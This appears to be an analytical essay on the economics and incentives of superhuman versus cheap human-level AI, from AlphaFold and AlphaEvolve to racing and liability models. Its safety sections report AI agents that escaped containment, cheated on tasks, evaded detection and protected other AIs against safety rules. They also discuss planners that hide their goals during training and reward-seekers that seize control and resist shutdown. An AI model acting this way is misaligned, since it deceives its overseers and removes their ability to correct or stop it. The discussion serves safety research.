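A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and working it out in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) reports more than 200 million predicted structures and over 3.3 million users, a scale that isn't in doubt even though Manyika is a senior Google executive.

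AlphaFold surpassed human ability mostly by learning to predict, as an imitator does, rather than by trying things out for a reward. Training adjusted the network to match many thousands of protein structures that biologists had already determined by experiment. These examples were measurements, not human guesses, so human skill at predicting structures did not limit how accurate AlphaFold could become.

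Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned in a similar way from records of past weather and storms. AFP reported in November 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

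So some superhuman results need neither reinforcement learning nor much search, but they do need a large archive of measured answers. Few fields have one. Contract law, for example, has no large record of which clauses prevented disputes.

Counting these achievements is easier than estimating their economic value. Suppose each protein structure would have cost a round $100,000 to determine by experiment. The whole set would then have cost $20 trillion, a fifth of the world economy, but nobody would have paid for more than a tiny part of it. AlphaFold's value depends on what researchers do with the structures they need. Suppose also that a better hurricane forecast lets officials evacuate 200 miles of coast instead of 250, and that evacuation costs $1 million a mile. The forecast then saves $50 million in one storm, which goes to residents and taxpayers rather than Google.

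### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better computer programs. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and a database of scored programs supplies the starting points for the next round. This is a milder form of search than the methods that worry safety researchers, because the test scores each program immediately and engineers can read the winning code before they use it.

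One of those programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Capacity can sit idle when, for example, jobs fill a machine's memory but not its processors. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that wastes less of this capacity. Over more than a year of use, the rule has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

Google DeepMind gives no dollar figure for the computing savings. Live in the Future's *Google's Algorithm-Writing AI Improved the Model That Powers It. Nobody Noticed* puts them at $500 million a year. If all of that comes from the 0.7% saving, Google's computing would have to cost about $71 billion a year. If it cost $30 billion, the saving would be $210 million. The $500 million estimate is unofficial and rough, but a gain in the hundreds of millions is plausible.

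It is less clear whether the rule is superhuman. Google's engineers had worked on the scheduler for years without finding it, but the rule is simple, so they might have found it with a few more months' effort. Some of AlphaEvolve's other work is plainly ordinary labour done faster. For example, tuning a kernel (a short piece of code that a chip runs repeatedly) used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

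A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) collected results from other fields, including 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants and twice the training speed for one of the largest models at the payments company Klarna. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, or about $30,000 at an assumed $2 a kilometre. This is thousands of times less than the saving in Google's data centres, even though the percentage is almost fifteen times larger, because the spending on routes is much smaller.

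### What a theorem is worth

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is among the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n grids. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger grids lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it to just above 2.37.

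In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The company credited an unnamed internal model (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*), so outsiders can't tell how much the result owes to imitation, reinforcement learning or search during use. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka soon published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), which explains the proof and gives an explicit algorithm. In November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and a computer has checked part of it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that a limit above 2 rules out the long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices can take almost as few steps as writing down their entries.

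The result is superhuman by any sensible test, but it may not make any computer faster. The exponent describes how the work grows as the grids get larger, but it leaves out a constant factor. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps and the schoolbook method takes n³, the new method is faster only when n is larger than C^(4/3). If C is 1,000, the grids must have more than 10,000 rows, which is realistic. If C is a million, they must have more than 100 million rows, and storing one such grid at two bytes a number would take 20 petabytes. Large constant factors are why earlier record-setting methods never came into practical use.

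AlphaEvolve sped up matrix multiplication too, without changing the exponent. It found a better way to split a large multiplication into pieces for Google's chips, which made one kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a training run that costs $500 million (an invented figure), this would save $5 million. Google can use the improvement the same day on hardware it already owns, and it keeps the whole saving because it pays for the computing itself.

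The lower bound also has some value, because the few dozen specialists working on the problem can stop spending time looking for a method with an exponent of 2.

The unit distance conjecture is even further from any product. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that another internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. No company spends money on this problem, so solving it doesn't reduce any existing cost.

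A theorem can still become valuable much later. Modern encryption relies on number theory that mathematicians developed centuries earlier with no such use in mind. But a company that wants revenue would do better to improve its scheduler, because it can't charge for a theorem it proves, and at a discount rate of 5%, a benefit that arrives in 50 years is worth only about 9% as much as the same benefit today.

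### Drugs and materials

A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a new drug and test it in living bodies. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two systems that appeared together in *Nature*, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin proposed a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people. Within hours, each system did the reading, refined hypotheses and interpreted data, work that would normally take a team weeks or months.

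A drug candidate still needs a lot of testing before it can become a medicine. If a drug takes ten years to develop and AI removes six months of early thinking, the drug arrives 5% sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote this forecast but warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time. For example, a trial of a treatment for gradual sight loss has to last long enough for patients' sight to change.

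Finding better drug candidates would matter more than finding them faster. Historically, roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, so a company pays for about ten sets of trials per success. If AI doubled the success rate, the company would pay for about five, saving money at the most expensive stage. This is also where AI that surpasses human chemists could be worth a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as the product of four stages, from asking questions to testing, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. That makes sense if a stage produces better candidates, but a longer list of equally good ones would only lengthen the queue for laboratory testing.

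The evidence on drugs so far mostly covers the early stages of development. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), finds no acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology comparable to that in mathematics. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can mainly automate some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

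Materials research has the same problem. Google DeepMind's GNoME learned from the known stable materials and suggested about ten times as many new ones. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones says that finding candidates this way is "often the beginning and not the end of a research process". Someone still has to make the material, find out whether it does anything useful and learn to manufacture it cheaply. A laboratory that can test 100 materials a year gains little from a list of hundreds of thousands unless it also knows which 100 to try.

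### Hours saved in ordinary research

The most direct evidence on everyday research comes from a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that AI saves these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Nearly half of them use AI every day.

Checking AI output uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If seven hours is the saving before checking, spending a quarter of it on checks leaves about five and a quarter hours, or 13% of a 40-hour week.

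US companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research, roughly two thirds of it on pay, so saving 13% of working time would be worth about $87 billion a year if the result holds widely. The true figure is probably much lower. The 13% comes from scientists recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and people judge their own time savings badly, as the METR experiment with programmers showed. But even a tenth of that sum would be about 17 times the unofficial estimate of AlphaEvolve's savings. This comparison is uneven because it sets one company's savings against a whole country's research, and it leaves out AlphaFold. Still, companies spend so much on ordinary research labour that a modest saving on it can be worth more than a spectacular discovery.

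Discoveries don't increase in proportion to the hours saved. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Suppose a laboratory generates ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. With AI, it generates 15 but can test only 11. It then tests 10% more hypotheses although it generates 50% more, and its backlog grows by four a month. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which could lower the value of the hypotheses they test.

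*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to AI from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed greater expertise.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. Data analysis was the largest use, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). Generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2% of sessions in the chat application and 2.1% in the coding tool, although the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. These low shares don't necessarily mean that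 Claude contributes little to idea generation, because thinking of an idea may take less time than analysing the data to test it.

Anthropic also modelled how much more research a fixed budget could produce if scientists adopted AI widely.

| Field | With present AI | If AI did everything except physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and statistics | About 2 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.4 times | 3 to 4 times |

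Nobody has observed gains like these, and the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. The ceiling is lower for chemistry because researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If that work took the same share of the budget and everything else became free, the earlier cost formula would give a gain of 2.5 times with strict bottlenecks and 3.1 times at an elasticity of 0.2. These gains wouldn't require AI to think of anything that a good scientist couldn't.

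### Choosing which experiments to run

Knowing which hypothesis to test first becomes more valuable as the backlog grows. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill in AI research, where experiments run on computers and give quick results. Its eight tasks include selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI system writes and runs the code for both the model and the human experts, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

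Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, so it would typically reach the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. With only eight tasks, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

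The better choice of experiments saves little money on tasks this small. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for the processor, 40 hours cost $100, so finishing in 17 saves less than $60. An average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, against $282 for Opus 5.5, so almost all of the saving comes from replacing labour. But a large AI company that spends $1 billion a year on experiments would get results that would otherwise cost $2.3 billion, if the same efficiency carried over.

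That is a big assumption, because the tasks have clean scores that arrive within minutes, and much of real research has neither clean scores nor quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. The models were also worse than the best experts at recognising a lucky result. Those experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

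Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' final solutions by originality. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts. Some substantially modified a part, but none contained a new part. This fits Byrnes's view that such systems recombine what people already know. But the human experts' solutions contained no new parts either. Of these, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. Skilful recombination was enough to beat good researchers, at least for a week's work on a well-defined problem.

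Choosing experiments is one part of the job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, because O\*NET's own descriptions are too vague to track automation. Epoch's list gets down to the level of watching a training run for faults and keeping a large cluster of chips working. Its staff rated each task from 0 to 5:

- At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient.
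- At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work.
- At 3, it does large parts under close direction.
- At 4, it completes most of the task, and a person supervises and approves the result.
- At 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

Epoch calls these ratings subjective and suggests that AI companies' internal benchmarks could provide better ones. The step from 4 to 5 may be worth more than all the others because it removes the cost of human checking, which otherwise limits the savings.

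### What famous successes leave out

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the ones they fail to solve. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on computing for each of 1,000 open problems and solves five. Each solution has cost $2 million on average, but anyone who sees only the announcements would think it cost $10,000. Unusually, Google DeepMind reported AlphaEvolve's overall results on a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Even this set favours AI, since AlphaEvolve needs problems whose solutions a program can score.

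The physicist Matthew Schwartz gives a less selective account in *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic. He let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, and it found links between calculations in physics and questions in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. Correct but pointless results can take specialists longer to discard than wrong ones.

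AI may also draw scientists toward problems that suit it and away from other problems. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, find that AI tools increase individual scientists' influence while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. If other problems are being neglected as a result, adding up the successes of scientists who use AI would overstate the gain, because it would leave out the work lost on those problems.

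Publicity also distorts the comparison between superhuman and human-level AI. A proof that settles an 80-year-old question makes news around the world, but nobody reports that a chemist finished an analysis three days sooner, and a company that saves 1% on its computing may prefer to keep that secret from its rivals.

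## Arguments on whether cheap human-level AI weakens the incentive to build riskier systems

Once human-level AI is cheap and companies use it wherever it is profitable, a developer can stop there or try to build a better system using riskier methods. The extra profit from a better system might be small in a crowded market but large for a company that fears a rival. The choice matters for safety only if imitative AI is safer than AI that selects actions for their long-run results, and researchers disagree about how much safer it is.

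### Whether imitators are safer

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI that imitates people well would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few people who did would then let everyone die. An AI that did both would be imitating people very poorly, and training corrects poor imitation.

They consider AI that plans over long periods much more dangerous, because developers train it to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates the worry with a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI trained to collect rewards might likewise seize the computer that records them, and then prevent anyone from switching it off. Byrnes adds that this kind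 of training can turn a rule against lying into a rule against getting caught.

Most of the paper responds to six arguments that imitators are dangerous. In one, a planner with its own goals forms inside the network. During training, it lets the network imitate people perfectly so that training doesn't change it, and after release it pursues its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such a planner would do nothing useful except approve the predictions made by other parts of the network, which is a trivial task. Because each training step adjusts the network to predict better, training would probably turn the planner into something more useful. They admit that this reply depends partly on the network's design.

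Another argument is that an imitator continuing a story about an AI conquering the world would carry out the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to conquer the world, so a faithful imitation of a human author would write a plan that fails in reality.

Their main argument has a weakness, though. Nobody has ever been able to control humanity, so history is little evidence of what a person with that ability, or a good copy of one, would do. This objection doesn't undermine the point that few people would accept extinction, but that point doesn't rule out tyranny. A company that ran a million fast copies of an imitator would also put it in a position that nobody in its training data had held, and imitators are least reliable where they have no examples.

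*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Cohen also co-wrote, is much less reassuring about imitation. Language models learn from almost everyone who writes, including liars, and a prompt can bring out a character with goals nobody chose, such as survival. Copies that share information quickly and write their own tools could then pursue ordinary human goals with more than human capabilities. The two papers are compatible because an AI can be unlikely to cause extinction and still deceive its users or do great damage.

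Misbehaviour by AI agents in 2026 has made the question more pressing. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio discusses agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. He suspects both reinforcement learning, which makes a system search for whatever gets rewarded, and the earlier training on human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and stay in control. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AIs, since doing so does not help achieve the user's goal. These explanations remain hypotheses because developers trained the leading models by both methods.

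Keeping a reward-seeking system close to an imitator may not make it safe either. Cohen and colleagues show that this common safeguard becomes unreliable when the imitator is a predictor that accounts for its own uncertainty. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor must assign some probability to strange behaviour, so the reward-seeking system can behave strangely while staying close to the imitator.

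The evidence that imitation is safer than long-term planning is stronger than the evidence that imitation is safe. This safety advantage may also be lost by the time human-level AI is widespread, because developers may need reinforcement learning, a riskier method, to make AI reliable enough for ordinary jobs. If they do, going beyond human level will mean using more of a method they already rely on.

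### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes a "Scientist AI" that could surpass people at prediction without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the proposal.

An imitator trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. The data for Scientist AI would instead record that a particular person made this claim on a particular date, and the system would separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true. It could then predict how liars and schemers behave without learning to act like them.

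Training would reward the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone reads its predictions. Before releasing an answer or letting another AI act, ordinary code around the predictor would use it to estimate the probability of specified harms, and would block the answer or action if it raised that probability too much.

The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a harmful plan needed 20 such errors, each with an independent 10% chance of arising by accident, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. Errors within one network are rarely independent, so the true chance could be far higher. Bengio and colleagues respond that nothing in the training would favour coordinated errors, and prove that dangerous predictors are unlikely if this and several other assumptions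 hold.

Much of the design still doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method, and their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could use the same mathematics to train an agent with similar guarantees, which would make the approach more useful commercially.

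Scientist AI could affect incentives in a way that cheap human-level AI can't, because it could offer some superhuman results without the riskier methods. AlphaFold and the hurricane model have shown that AI can predict better than people where good measurements exist. Funding for the idea is small. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Canada and Germany have given Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, CAN$300 million. Anthropic's customers paid about that much every day or two in the third quarter.

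### A pricing example

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20 for a human-level service and up to $30 for a superhuman one, and that running either costs nothing. If no other company sells either service, the developer of the superhuman one can charge $30. If several companies already sell the human-level service at cost, the buyer can get it for free and will pay at most $10 for the superhuman one.

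A company with the exclusive right to sell the human-level service already earns 20. Moving to the superhuman service would raise this to 30, a gain of 10. But if a rival were about to launch a superhuman service, the company would lose its customer even at a price of zero. Launching first would then be worth 30, because the company would otherwise earn nothing.

In the next case, the developer also pays a charge of 15 for using the riskier method, through insurance, legal liability or a tax. The charge represents the average cost of the harm the method might do.

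| Developer's position | Earns if it doesn't build | Earns if it builds | Gain | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sells a comparable service | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Human-level service sells at cost | 0 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Protected seller of the human-level service | 20 | 30 | 10 | −5 |
| The same seller, about to lose its customer to a rival | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

The charge stops the developer in the saturated market and the protected seller, but not the developer in the empty market or the seller under threat. But the developer in the empty market would prefer to build the human-level service if it could do so safely, because it would earn 20 instead of 15.

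The threatened seller builds the improved system even though it makes people collectively worse off. The buyer already has a service worth 20, so the improvement adds only 10 of value while adding 15 of risk. The seller builds it mainly to keep its income.

The threat depends on whether the newcomer also pays the charge. The newcomer would earn only 10 from its superhuman service, because the old seller would rather give its human-level service away than lose the customer. If the newcomer also had to pay 15, it would stay out, and the old seller would face no threat. A charge that everyone pays therefore stops both companies from building. If the newcomer works in a country without such a charge, or believes the risk is small, both have a reason to build.

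### When the substitute is good enough

In the saturated market, the price of the superhuman service depends on how much better it is than the nearly free human-level service. Weak links in the buyer's work reduce that difference. If they prevent the buyer from using most of the extra ability, the superhuman service may be worth 22 instead of 30, and the developer earns 2. A safe predictor of the kind Bengio proposes could have a similar effect. If a service worth 27 were available from it at cost, the developer of a riskier system worth 30 would earn only 3.

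Averages can be misleading here because a few buyers may value better results far more than the rest. Suppose 100 buyers each value human-level service at 20. Ninety-nine of them value superhuman service at 30, and one, perhaps a chip designer, values it at 3,000. If human-level service is free, the developer could earn 1,000 by charging everyone 10 for the superhuman service, or 2,980 by selling it only to the chip designer. Cheap human-level AI would hardly weaken the incentive to serve that buyer.

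The protected seller has a different reason for caution, because a new service would replace some of its existing profits. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that for this reason a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive industry would. In the example, the superhuman service brings in 30 but ends 20 of existing income, so it adds only 10. Companies that earn a lot from human-level AI therefore have some reason to leave the market as it is, as long as they feel safe from competitors. This reason disappears once competition removes those profits.

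### Vanished margins and cheap research

A company that sells human-level service at cost may have to develop a better one. If it owes 8 a year on its data centres, it will go bankrupt without a better product, and even the 10 from a superhuman service would save it.

Such a company may also ignore much of the risk. Suppose the charge of 15 comes from a 1% chance of doing damage worth 1,500, and courts make developers pay for the damage. A company with assets of 100 can pay at most 100, so its expected payment is 1 instead of 15. The threat of a lawsuit would then barely affect its decision, but compulsory insurance or a tax paid in advance would still influence it.

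Fast copying weakens the incentive again. If rivals can train their own models on the superhuman system's answers and catch up within three months, a developer that hoped to earn 10 a year earns 2.5 in total. Distillation already allows this kind of copying, so a developer may prefer to let someone else take the cost and risk of going first.

Economists have found similarly mixed effects in other industries. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reported that British firms produced the most valuable patents when competition was moderate. They argued that a firm level with its rivals innovates to get ahead, whereas one that has fallen behind sees too little profit in catching up. By this reasoning, saturation would push the few leading AI companies to go further and discourage many of the others.

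Revenue from human-level AI can pay for the development of superhuman AI only if sellers keep some of the value. Where competition has driven prices down to cost, companies have a strong motive to build something better but no profit to spend on it, so they depend on investors who expect the next product to earn more.

Cheap human-level AI also makes research cheaper, which matters in every kind of market. If developing the superhuman service costs 12 with human researchers, nobody will do it for a return of 10. If human-level AI can do the research for 4, the same project makes a profit of 6. Safety research gets cheaper too, so the net effect on risk depends on what companies and governments use the AI to research.

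### Racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk of disaster). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to one another.

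If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up can draw level by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It lets the leader win only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level no higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the risk is 80%.

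Cheap human-level AI could narrow the gaps between teams, because they could all rent the same AI researchers, and it could let more teams enter the race. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about capabilities can each increase the danger. Information can do so because a team that knows exactly how close its rivals are also knows how much safety it must give up to beat them.

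But saturation might also lower e, because people who already have cheap human-level doctors, engineers and teachers lose less if another company gets further ahead. If the lead shrank to 0.1 and e fell to 0.25, the leader's safety level would return to 0.4.

Between hostile countries, e would probably fall much less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists national security as one of the pressures towards more autonomous AI, and compares the race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both sides accepted a risk of nuclear war to gain an advantage. A human-level system that defends a power grid well against human attackers may fail against a superhuman AI. How capable a country's AI needs to be depends on what its rivals have, so a country can't settle for human-level AI unless it believes its rivals will too.

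### The market beyond imitation

Byrnes expects AI development to continue even after human-level AI is everywhere, because developers will want the "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can found new sciences and industries. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that if language models can't serve that market, developers will either change them until they can or invent something else, and that both approaches will produce systems that choose actions by their consequences.

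By another estimate, human-level AI might supply much of this value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a figure of about $10 quadrillion as the present value of human-level AI. At a discount rate of 5%, that equals $500 trillion a year. If Byrnes means a quadrillion dollars a year, and Russell's figure includes everything human-level AI could do, about half of that market wouldn't need superhuman AI. If Byrnes means a one-time total, human-level AI would be worth ten times that total. Both figures are too rough to settle how the value divides between human-level and superhuman AI.

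However, Byrnes's conclusion about incentives doesn't depend on an exact figure. A company that kept only 0.01% of a quadrillion dollars a year would earn $100 billion, not far below the current combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two bigger reasons to doubt the conclusion are that, at the same discount rate, income that starts in 30 years is worth only 23% as much as income that starts now, and that most of the benefit of past inventions has gone to people other than the inventors.

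Limits on human examples also give developers a reason to go beyond imitation. Like the best help desk agents, a model that already works at the level of the best examples would gain little from more of them. New examples become scarcer, too, as people stop doing the work that AI has taken over. A developer that has to show customers a better model every year will then look for other sources of improvement. Reinforcement learning is an obvious one, since a program can score new attempts indefinitely. Measurements of the physical world are another, and predicting them doesn't require a system that plans.

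### How much risk a richer society would accept

People who are already comfortable have more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from another rise in income. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models this trade-off. Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. The yearly risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue using the AI.

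As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should stop once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much at a γ of 1 and a quarter as much at a γ of 2.

Jones finds that society should continue for 40 years if γ is 1, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted about a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should never start.

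The same formula can be applied after human-level AI has safely raised consumption by 31%, the earlier estimate of the output gain at an elasticity of 0.5. At a γ of 2, the ratio would then be 8.2, and society should accept a further risk of only 1.8% instead of 4%. At a γ of 3, it should accept no further risk. Cheap human-level AI could therefore make a cautious society considerably more cautious, provided that most people share in the gains.

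Longer lives could reverse this result. Jones also considers a single decision to adopt a more advanced AI, with all the extinction risk coming at once. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

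At a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk, but halving the death rate justifies a great deal, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption. The acceptable risk from superhuman AI therefore depends on whether these medical advances require it. If large numbers of human-level AI researchers could safely halve the death rate, society would have that benefit before deciding whether to build superhuman AI. At a γ of 2, the largest acceptable risk from building it would then be about 4% rather than 29%.

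Jones's model describes what a society that weighs everyone's welfare should choose, but companies don't choose that way. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. Societies give up less by waiting when human-level AI already provides large benefits, which is perhaps the best argument that saturation should make them more careful.

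### When skipping the checks pays

Human-level AI might bring risks of its own. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly, while the cost of checking the result hardly falls because it depends on human time. They expect a growing share of work to become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which makes it profitable for companies to use AI without checking its work.

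Suppose a lawyer's check of an AI contract review costs $100. The check would catch an error that occurs in one review in a hundred and does $20,000 of damage, an average of $200 per review. If the firm that sells the reviews bears only a quarter of the damage, skipping the check saves it $100 and costs it an average of $50. The firm therefore gains $50 per review by skipping a check that would have saved everyone together, including the firm, a net $100.

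Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of people who can check AI's work to get worse. Beginners become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can judge the results later. Experts also help replace themselves when they turn what they know into training data. Using AI to check AI may create false confidence, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors. Bengio's proposed guardrail has this problem too, unless its different training leads it to miss different errors. If it does, a trustworthy checker could be one of the most valuable products in a saturated market.

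Skipping checks also affects the decision to build a superhuman system. If customers can't tell which system caused which harm, or the harm falls on people who never bought the service, the developer pays for only part of the expected harm. In the pricing example, a developer that paid for a quarter of the expected harm of 15 would pay 3.75 and gain 6.25 by building, even though human-level service was already selling at cost. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies pay for such damage. In the example, those rules would stop the developer only if they made it pay for more than two thirds of the expected harm.

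## What developers and investors have done

Between 2024 and late 2026, the leading developers relied more and more on reinforcement learning while their revenue from ordinary work multiplied. Investors also put more than $3 billion into startups that expect other methods to overtake today's language models. So the industry kept trying to go beyond imitation despite its commercial success. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their strongest models, citing safety concerns.

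These years only partly test the arguments about incentives. Saturation has not arrived, because AI agents still fail at much ordinary paid work. There is also no AI industry without profitable human-level products to compare with this one. Revenue, ability and dangerous incidents all grew at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them changed developers' behaviour.

### The move to reinforcement learning

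From 2018 to 2023, developers improved language models mainly by using more computing power to train them to predict text. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the computing power used for this training grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, or about tenfold every ten months. The next tenfold increase, for GPT-4.5, took about two years, and OpenAI quietly retired that model. Developers turned instead to giving pre-trained models large amounts of reinforcement learning.

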